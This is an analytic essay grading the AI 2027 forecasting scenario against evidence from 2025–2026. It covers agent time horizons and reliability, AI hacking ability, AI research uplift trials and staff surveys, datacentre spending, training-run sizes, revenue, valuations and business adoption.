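A deeper problem is that doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the human time, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best 80% horizons in mid-2025, at 20 to 25 minutes, were near the top of that range. Each doubling since then has probably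 required a bigger gain in ability than the ones before it, so a pace computed from logarithms somewhat understates progress in 2026.

METR released a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. A time horizon for software tasks doesn't measure that weakness, which bears directly on AI 2027's claims about agents.

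### Agents: impressive and unreliable

AI 2027 describes the agents of mid-2025 as "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice. Its authors graded this as broadly accurate, and added that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than they expected. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, closely matches the scenario's personal assistant. Its launch page showed it booking a trip on Expedia, and it struggled to win many users. A prediction that a new product will be unreliable is fairly safe, so it shouldn't earn much credit by itself.

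The footnotes to the early 2026 chapter make riskier predictions, giving Agent-1's scores on three benchmarks. The table compares these with the best scores at the end of 2025. The starting score for OSWorld is the one AI 2027 gives for OpenAI's Operator. The other starting scores and all the results come from Epoch AI. The last column applies the straight-line formula.

| Benchmark | Start | Predicted for early 2026 | Best score, end of 2025 | Pace |
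|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 38% | 80% | 72.6% | 0.82 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 85% | 82% | 0.94 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.3 | 1.13 | 0.75 |

These paces are far higher than the 0.19 for SWE-bench Verified, and they may be slight underestimates, since the predictions still had a few weeks or months to run. But the starting scores for Cybench and RE-Bench date from around the end of 2024, so any progress between then and the scenario's publication in April slightly inflates their paces. The RE-Bench score also comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

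An agent can score well on a benchmark and still be unreliable. On OSWorld, a score of 72.6% is slightly above a typical person's, but it still means failing more than one task in four, on jobs as simple as adding page numbers to a document. Errors also compound over a long job. An agent that completes each of five steps 80% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes all five only 33% of the time.

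Whether a model has a chance to correct itself matters a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) concerns software engineering (SWE) tasks that need no new ideas and whose results are easy to check. Its author estimated in March 2026 that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. That is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and the author had expected it to be about four times longer. On ordinary work picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The same models therefore have time horizons 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on ordinary work.

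This is because the model can write its own tests and work against them for as long as its budget lasts. When it makes a bad decision, a test fails and it tries again. Easy checking also lets AI companies train models heavily on tasks of this kind. On tasks where the model can't tell whether its work is good, its mistakes go uncorrected.

In a test on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each after one or two hours of written guidance. The code quality was low, and the AI tended to stop before the work was done and sometimes needed reminding of its priorities. On a hard AI research task that also had a clear measure of success, it made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. This is close to AI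 2027's description of Agent-1 as a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

Even on the favourable tasks, time horizons are much shorter at high reliability. The author expected the 50% horizon on them to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be more like hours or days. Whether the scenario's forecast of three working weeks at 80% came true therefore depends partly on the tasks. It probably did not on METR's suite but may well have on easily checked software, although nobody has published an 80% figure for such work and the scenario's model wasn't forecasting it.

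METR tested judgment more directly in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

In August, however, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste. But those tests also used tasks with checkable answers. It is still unclear whether good judgment on such tasks carries over to tasks without checkable answers, and METR's results suggest that by late 2026 it hadn't carried over very far.

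AI systems had mixed results on long tasks outside software and research. AI 2027 predicted that in early 2026 Agent-1 still wouldn't be able to beat a video game it hadn't played before. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. The prediction was therefore right for early 2026 but outdated within months. Pokémon is a lenient test, though, because the internet is full of guides to it. On the newer Slay the Spire 2, agents with software built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

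In August, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she couldn't establish whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including invitations, food and a budget. She was sure that none had planned a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, because people would pay for that and she would have heard about it. She expects weak reliability and judgment to hurt agents badly in a real project that size. So AI 2027 was right that agents would be unreliable in 2025, and its description still fitted in the second half of 2026, except for checkable work.

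### Hacking

In the scenario, the same training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web without help also makes it "a good hacker" in late 2025. By February 2027, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once.

AI's hacking ability has developed close to the dates in AI 2027. During 2025 OpenAI raised its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and by the end of the year the best Cybench score was 82%, just short of the 85% that AI 2027 expected in early 2026. AI 2027's own February 2026 grading rated AI's help to human hackers very strong but was uncertain how well AI could hack alone. The Redwood Research author tested this a few weeks later and found models "quite good" at working alone, especially with a moderate amount of supporting software.

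That puts strong assistance to human hackers at the end of 2025, on schedule, and capable hacking by AI alone in early 2026, a few months late at most. AI 2027 doesn't specify which of the two makes Agent-1 a good hacker. The later date is probably fairer, because the scenario attributes the skill to training for agents that work by themselves. The claim that hacking ability is a by-product of this training is harder to confirm, because the Redwood author attributes part of the ability to models' extensive specialist knowledge, which would have helped even without training as coding agents.

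## How much AI speeds up AI research

In AI 2027, coding skill matters mainly because it speeds up OpenBrain's own research. The scenario expresses this speedup as an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is 1.5x in early 2026, about 1.9x by the end of 2026, and 3x with Agent-2 in January 2027. The multiplier rises by about 0.4 during 2026 and then by about 1.1 within weeks. A real multiplier of 1.9x in December 2026 would therefore match the scenario without showing that 3x is close.

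### What uplift compares

Uplift is hard to measure because it compares the work people do with AI to the work they would have done without it, which we can't observe. People also change what they work on when they have AI. In a report on its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, so the gain in speed is large. But if the researcher wouldn't have bothered to build it by hand, the gain in value may be small.

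Uplift to research labour is lower than coding uplift because it also covers work such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If coding takes a share s of researchers' time and AI speeds up nothing else, a coding uplift of u gives:

labour uplift = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / u)

If researchers spend half their time coding, a 4x speedup in coding makes them 1.6x as fast overall, and even instant coding would only double their speed.

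The progress multiplier is even lower than the labour uplift because research also needs chips to run experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that a company spends its research budget efficiently. A 1% increase in one input then raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, so 1% more labour would add about a third of a percent. If the rule also holds for large changes, a labour uplift of 1.6x raises research effort by a factor of 1.6^(1/3), or about 1.17. A company could therefore truthfully report 4x on coding and have a progress multiplier below 1.2x.

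Some evidence points against such tight bottlenecks. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding had been half the work, and each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, their output of both code and research could at most have doubled. Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One objection in the discussion of his post is that faster coding lets teams test more ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. On that view, lines of code are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research, because most of the extra code adds little to it.

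### Trials with and without AI

The cleanest way to estimate how long work would take without AI is to forbid AI on some tasks at random. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed their planned tasks before METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is an uplift of 1 / 1.19, or 0.84x.

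AI slowed the developers in the trial, though they had expected it to speed them up. Economics experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts 38%, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up, but weaker evidence about the speed-up at AI companies, whose staff work on different projects and often have newer models.

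METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks across 143 software projects. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, which are uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so both include no effect.

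METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

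A few missing tasks can change the measured uplift a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 4 hours each by hand and 6% less time with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Without the tenth task, the uplift is 1.06x. With it, the developer does 56 hours of work in about 36, an uplift of 1.56x.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for differences in speed-up between tasks and between developers. The speed-up was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who gained most. So even the most promising tasks that developers submitted gained only modestly. The data exclude the tasks they held back, which METR thinks were a minority. The true uplift for these developers in late 2025 was probably somewhat above 1.2x, but we can't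 tell from the trial how far above.

### Asking the staff

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but they bring back the problem of people misjudging their own speed.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Median 3x in speed, 1.4x–2x in value |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Top 30 users of Claude Code, its coding agent | Median 1.25x |
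| Anthropic, published by February 2026 | Technical staff | Median 2x for coding |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Staff, asked about Claude Mythos Preview | Geometric mean 4x |

Academics and PhD students were the largest group of METR's respondents, at 129, ahead of 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who founded or managed companies or teams. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, and METR paid about 70% of those who did, as Angels Den points out. People who like AI tools are probably more willing to answer a long survey about them. Clawdbytes (2026) reports that respondents, looking back, put their value uplift for March 2025 at about 1.3x and expected 2.5x by March 2027. But AI slowed developers down in METR's first trial, which included March 2025. The trial studied different people and a different question, but its result is a reason to suspect that the survey's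 figures are too high.

Anthropic's surveys appear to show a steep trend. In its August update, the AI Futures Project compared the 1.25x speedup from September with the 4x from April. The extra speed (the multiplier minus one) grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual rate of improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that a steady bias would not change the growth rate. That is true if staff always overstate the extra speed by the same factor. For example, halving both figures gives a rise from 0.125 to 1.5, which is still twelvefold.

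But the two surveys used different statistics and different respondents. High estimates raise a geometric mean more than a median. If five people report 1.2x, 1.5x, 2x, 4x and 10x, the median is 2x and the geometric mean is 2.7x. Real answers vary this widely too. One reader of the AI Futures Project's grading noted that staff estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% speed-up to 700%. An Anthropic system card that wunan discusses on LessWrong gives a median of 2x and an ordinary mean of over 3x for the same power users. So part of the jump from 1.25x to 4x probably comes from the change of statistic. The change of respondents may have had the opposite effect, because the heaviest users of Claude Code would be expected to report larger gains than other staff.

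Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Cunningham and colleagues find that the gains reported in such surveys are clearly trending upward but that their size is hard to interpret. The surveys seem to support no stronger conclusion than that.

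Some estimates combine several kinds of evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated the overall uplift to AI research labour at 1.7x, and Kokotajlo cited this in August when he set his own median for coding uplift at 2x. He treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The 1.7x and 2x estimates are hard to reconcile because, by the formula for labour uplift, a 2x coding uplift gives 1.7x overall only if coding takes about 82% of researchers' time. Either AI also helps with other research work, which seems likely, or one of the estimates is wrong.

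### Inside Anthropic in autumn 2026

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then judged how much of any change in pace came from AI, which avoids asking employees how productive they feel.

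METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

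METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But Lorica (2026) stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x across different choices, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies.

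This figure covers all progress, while AI 2027's multiplier covers only algorithms, so it needs converting before the two can be compared. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes overall progress 1.8x as fast. AI 2027 attributes half of progress to algorithms, so 0.5 + 0.5m = 1.8, which gives a multiplier m of 2.6, well above the scenario's 1.9x for the end of 2026. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times converts to multipliers from about 1.5x to 4.2x, roughly from the scenario's value for early 2026 to its value for March 2027. The 1.4x figure that includes other companies converts to about 1.6x.

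The conversion probably makes the scenario's forecast look slightly better than it should. If algorithms account for 70% of progress instead of half, the central multiplier drops from 2.6x to about 2.1x. Benchmarks of well-specified tasks also favour the skills that AI companies can train most easily, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could speed up progress on such tasks without speeding up progress on broader ones. Even so, the central estimate matches or exceeds the scenario's, and no earlier measurement had given such direct evidence of this.

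Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because the details could help other AI developers move faster.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, although its public wording suggested otherwise. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher factor plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but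 thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported a much higher figure in the same week. Staff who tried an unreleased Anthropic model reportedly found themselves 12 times as productive. The report is secondhand and has the same weakness as the staff surveys.

METR's latest experiment may avoid the problem of developers who won't work without AI, because it gives everyone AI and varies the model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. In September, Cunningham and colleagues had called for trials like this, which measure the benefit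 of extra capability.

The pilot can't measure the total uplift, because nobody worked without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5x as fast as they would have been alone, Fable 5 would make them 2.7x as fast, but the 1.5x is only a guess. The task also has a clear measure of success, and models do best on such tasks. The pilot shows that the gain from one model to the next can be large, at least on this sort of work, and its result doesn't depend on people's estimates of their own speed.

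### The dispute over 17%

In the spring of 2026, before most of this evidence existed, uplift had the lowest score in the AI Futures Project's grading. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued that it was also the most important score. He wrote that uplift was, by the project's own estimate, only 17% of what the project had predicted, while the 65% average mostly reflected things such as benchmark scores and datacentre construction.

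Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland replied that the low score was mainly due to the starting value, which they had lowered after METR's first trial came out. Kokotajlo said the slope was similar to what they had expected, but the whole line had shifted down. Newman accepted the point and corrected his post.

The replies differ on what the number means. Kokotajlo treated it as a pace of 0.17, which a reader could misinterpret as progress at 17% of the expected speed. Lifland wrote that the pace was "17% slower than we predicted", which would be 0.83, but this looks like a slip because the published text fits 0.17. The project's grading puts uplift at the end of 2025 close to its original estimate for the start of the scenario, so A is nearly equal to S in the pace formula and the result must be near zero. A pace of 0.83 would also have been above the project's average, yet Lifland called the number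 "so low" in his comment.

Newman's original wording was also wrong, because it described a pace as a level. If uplift had been 17% of a predicted 1.5x, it would have been about 0.26x, meaning AI would have made researchers almost four times slower.

Invented numbers show what a wrong starting value does to a forecast of uplift. Suppose forecasters believe that uplift is 1.20x in April 2025 and predict 1.50x a year later. In April 2026 their best estimate is 1.25x:

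pace = (1.25 − 1.20) / (1.50 − 1.20) ≈ 0.17

Then a trial convinces them that uplift in April 2025 was 0.95x, a slight slowdown. That means uplift has risen by 0.30, the predicted amount, so the pace is 1.

The two scores lead to very different forecasts. If these forecasters had expected uplift to keep rising by 0.30 a year and reach 2x in December 2027, correcting the starting point but keeping the same slope would move 2x to October 2028, ten months later. Stretching the original forecast to 0.17 times its pace would move it to April 2041.

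An error in the growth rate matters more for a forecast than an error in the level. If growth is steady and the forecast only starts too high, every later milestone arrives late by the same amount, here ten months. If growth is half as fast as predicted, the delay is longer for more distant milestones. The same holds when the extra speed grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, starting from half the predicted extra speed delays each milestone by one doubling, or five months.

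So Newman was right that uplift is central to the forecast, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were right that 0.17 shouldn't set its speed. But their defence has a weak point, because lowering the starting value makes growth look faster even if the lower value is wrong. If uplift in April 2025 was really 1.10x in the example, the pace is 0.5, and the forecasters have excused growth that was too slow. It is not obvious how far METR's trial should have moved the estimate, since it covered open-source developers while AI 2027's multiplier is about a leading AI company, and nobody can now run the same trial on OpenAI as it was in early 2025.

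The scenario also complicates grading by giving separate values for public models and for those a company keeps in-house. The February grading compared one estimate with both. By August the project had split them, and uplift still scored far below the other measures. In November, the project's Q3.5 update put AI's speed-up of research five months ahead of the scenario. Taken literally, that means a multiplier of at least 3x, above the 2.6x that METR's central estimate implies. The measure went from the project's worst score to well ahead of schedule in nine months, so it still partly reflects changing estimates. METR's range of roughly 1.5x to 4.2x better represents what is known.

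## Datacentres, revenue, adoption and jobs

AI 2027 gives the most numbers on datacentre spending and power use, the size of training runs, and AI revenue. It is much vaguer about how AI spreads through the rest of the economy. By late 2026, spending and revenue were ahead of the scenario, training runs were far smaller than it predicted, and the job market had changed only a little.

### Spending on datacentres

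Dean projects that worldwide capital spending on AI datacentres (long-lasting items such as buildings, power equipment and chips) will rise from $270 billion in 2024 to $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In a footnote to the early 2026 chapter, the AI Futures Project also gives $400 billion for 2025 but calls it a doubling, which doesn't fit Dean's figure of $270 billion for 2024.

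The closest real figure is the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investment memo from May, puts it at about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from the year before, which implies about $410 billion for 2025. Longterm Wiki, a website with AI-written summaries, lists the companies' February plans at a slightly lower $645–670 billion. Both totals are above $600 billion, though company accounts would be better evidence.

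The real totals and the predicted ones don't cover the same things. The four companies also spend money on ordinary servers and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses. Dean's total leaves those out but includes the AI datacentres of everyone else, such as Oracle, xAI and the large Chinese companies. Comparing growth rates avoids most of this problem. By Dean's figures the four companies spent $226 billion in 2024, so the exponential formula gives:

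pace = ln(725 / 226) / ln(600 / 270) ≈ 1.46

Spending has therefore grown about one and a half times as fast as predicted, if AI's share of it hasn't fallen. Dean expected that share to rise, with AI servers going from 44% of the four companies' spending in 2024 to 57% in 2025. When Dean wrote, the companies had announced $320 billion of spending for 2025, and they spent about $90 billion more than that.

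On the scenario's website, the AI Futures Project's summary box for 2026 shows "global AI capex" of $1 trillion. The small print defines this as the cost of all the AI computing power then in use, including chips bought in earlier years, so a single year's spending of $725 billion can't be judged a miss against it.

Power capacity is a useful check on what the money has bought. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives 1.9 GW for 2025, against the scenario's 2 GW, so growth from 0.6 GW was 0.96 times as fast as the scenario predicted. The same analysis cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. It also cites testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion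 on computing power this year, three times as much as last year.

| Measure | Scenario | Actual or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2025 | $400 billion on AI datacentres worldwide | About $410 billion by four US companies, for all purposes |
| Spending in 2026 | $600 billion on AI datacentres worldwide | About $725 billion by the same four companies |
| Leading company's power, late 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW (OpenAI) |
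| Leading company's power, 2026 | 6 GW | 5–6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Leading company's computing costs, 2025 | $16 billion | About $17 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's computing costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI) |

The Galileo Research memo cites an Epoch AI figure of about 30 GW for AI datacentres worldwide, close to Dean's 29 GW for 2026. Dean's figure for 2027 is 62 GW, which could be harder to reach because, according to the memo, buyers now wait more than three years for a large electrical transformer.

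In the scenario, OpenBrain's 2 GW is spread over several campuses, linked by fibre so well that they work almost as a single datacentre. The real sites are also spread out. The largest in December 2025 was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. It drew 626 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power*, or about a third of OpenAI's total power at the time. New Carlisle reached 910 MW in March 2026, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 took the lead in June with 946 MW. A company that wanted to train one model on all its chips would have needed the kind of links AI 2027 describes. There is no sign in the training runs of 2025 and 2026 that any company tried this.

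### Training runs

Companies train a model in two main stages, first pretraining it to predict text and then using reinforcement learning to reward it for doing tasks well. The training compute totals in AI 2027 cover both stages. Agent-0 finishes training in May 2025 at 10^27 FLOP, and Agent-1 uses 4×10^27 FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026.

In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It stressed that it was very unsure because companies no longer publish these figures. Dean put OpenAI's largest pretraining run of 2024 at about 3×10^26 FLOP, and that run was probably GPT-4.5. At that size, it would be less than a third as large as Agent-0 and about a thirteenth as large as Agent-1.

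Firmer evidence came in December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes a further remark that many "used considerably less" and links to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

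A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses five times the compute GPT-4 took in 2022 and a fortieth of what Agent-1 takes. The scenario has a 200-fold increase over GPT-4 by February 2026, so a fivefold increase gives a pace of at most ln(5) / ln(200), or 0.30. But Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If one of them took 10^27 FLOP, which is only a guess, the pace would be 0.74, and the run would still be only the size of Agent-0 and about a year late.

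### Why spending can match when the runs don't

The scenario gets its training runs from a chain of shares. For Agent-1, Dean assumes 18 million H100-equivalents in the world, of which the leading company uses 9%, and it devotes 40% of those to training. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and in practice achieves about 30% of that. Over eight months, or 2.1×10^7 seconds, the calculation is:

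18 million × 0.09 × 0.4 ≈ 650,000 chips

650,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 2.1×10^7 ≈ 4×10^27 FLOP

The result is all the compute the company uses for training during those months. It equals the size of a single run only if the company puts all of that compute into one model. In practice, companies train many models of different sizes, abandon some, and repeat the later stages of training for each new release. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 10^27 FLOP for training in 2024, but only about 3×10^26 for its largest pretraining run.

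A company that runs a million H100-equivalents for a year at the same 30% utilization gets about 10^28 FLOP. OpenAI probably had at least that much in 2025, since its capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during the year and an H100 needs roughly 1 kW. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use 1% of that. Companies can therefore buy as many chips as AI 2027 predicted, or more, and still train models that are small by its standards.

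The rest of the computing power goes to customers, generating training data and experiments. For 2025, Dean expected 30% to go to customers, 20% to generating data and 5% to experiments, with the share for experiments reaching 35% at the end of 2027. That share may have risen much sooner. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if companies use their chips mainly to find better methods rather than to make each model as large as possible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they divide their computing power, which would settle the question.

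AI 2027 clearly overestimated the size of training runs, but the smaller runs don't show that AI progress was slow. Capabilities came fairly close to the scenario's pace with a small fraction of the predicted training compute, so algorithms must have improved more than the AI Futures Project expected. A score for run size would wrongly suggest that progress had stalled or reversed, since the growth in run size measured from GPT-4.5 would be zero or negative.

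If algorithms contribute more than half of AI progress, as Kaplan's account suggests, Anthropic's AI R&D progress multiplier is probably closer to 2x than to 2.6x. However, companies now have the chips for much larger training runs than they have tried. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a run 40 times larger would add, so the fact that they haven't tried one could mean either that easy progress remains or that large runs are no longer worth the money.

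### Revenue

Revenue is AI 2027's clearest success. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In February the AI Futures Project gave revenue and valuation an average pace of 0.80, as Lifland explained on Second Thoughts. Valuation scored only 0.44, so revenue must have scored about 1.16.

The lead then grew. In the scenario, the leading company's revenue is $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd reports that Anthropic's was around $65 billion that month, already above the $55 billion the scenario predicts for the end of the year. If the scenario's company kept growing at its September to December rate, it would reach $65 billion in about February 2027. Anthropic got there four or five months earlier, a pace of about 1.25 times the scenario's.

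Most other forecasters were further off. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd may have been too optimistic, with a median forecast of $225 billion for all the frontier companies by the end of the year.

OpenAI was the leading company when the AI Futures Project graded 2025, but Anthropic has since taken the lead, and Todd compares it with the scenario. Switching to the current leader is fair because OpenBrain stands for whichever company leads, though it favours high scores. The switch probably makes little difference here. If Anthropic was growing at between 5 and 10 times a year over the summer, it was earning $44–50 billion in July. That leaves $50–56 billion for OpenAI, so both companies were probably ahead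 of the scenario's leader.

The change of leader fits AI 2027's plot less well than the revenue does. In the scenario, OpenBrain has more computing power than any rival, and its lead grows. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI was at best narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind in computing power and that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. Within a year, Anthropic had the highest revenue that Todd could find. At least in this period, the company with the most chips didn't pull away from the others.

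It is hard to say how long the growth will last. The AI Futures Project noted in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold each year for several years, but it expected growth to slow soon and used a current rate of 5–7 times a year. Starting from $65 billion in September, even fivefold growth a year would take Anthropic past $100 billion around the end of 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose work Dean drew on, forecast that OpenBrain would reach $100 billion in mid-2027. It also noted that a rise from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would be the fastest ever.

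### Valuations and the stock market

Valuations fell behind the scenario in 2025, but by spring 2026 Lifland thought they were close to the $1 trillion predicted for April. He relied partly on secondary markets, where existing shareholders sell their shares privately. Prices there valued OpenAI and Anthropic at slightly above $1 trillion each, and Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $900 billion valuation. A commenter on Second Thoughts preferred official figures and gave $852 billion for OpenAI. Growth to that figure from $300 billion in April 2025 is 0.87 times the scenario's pace, compared with 1 using secondary-market prices.

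The targets for December 2026 are much higher. The AI Futures Project's grading gives $2.5 trillion, but Lifland later read the scenario as showing $3 trillion. The commenter expected about $2 trillion, which Lifland called reasonable. Reaching $2 trillion would mean a pace of 0.89 against the lower target and 0.82 against the higher one.

Valuations can lag AI 2027's forecast while revenue is ahead of it because investors have paid less for each dollar of revenue than the scenario assumed. The scenario's $2.5 trillion valuation is about 45 times its leading company's annualized revenue. In the spring, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $60 billion of revenue and were worth a little over $2 trillion on secondary markets, or about 35 times their revenue. Investors may have expected growth to slow sooner than it does in the scenario. The difference matters less for judging the scenario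 than it would for an investor, because the events of the 2027 chapters depend more on chips than on high share prices.

AI 2027 also predicts that the stock market will rise by 30% in 2026, led by OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that make the best use of AI assistants. It doesn't name an index, and the year isn't over, but some of the details already look wrong. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* mentions that in July OpenAI was still planning its first public share sale, so its rise in value hadn't lifted any stock index by then. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* reported in the spring that fear of AI had hit software stocks hard. The scenario doesn't mention investors marking down companies whose products AI might replace.

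### How widely businesses use AI

Adoption is hard to grade because AI 2027 describes it mostly in words rather than numbers. In the scenario, savvy people automate routine parts of their jobs in early 2026, and many companies find ways to fit agents into their work. Both predictions are true, but they would be true at almost any level of adoption.

Survey estimates of that level vary widely. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), compares several surveys.

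| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | About 20% |
| National household survey | Employed people who use AI at work | Over 40% |
| Ramp, a company that manages business expenses | Its clients that pay for AI | Over 50% |
| Survey of executives | Employees of US firms who use AI at work | Over 80% |

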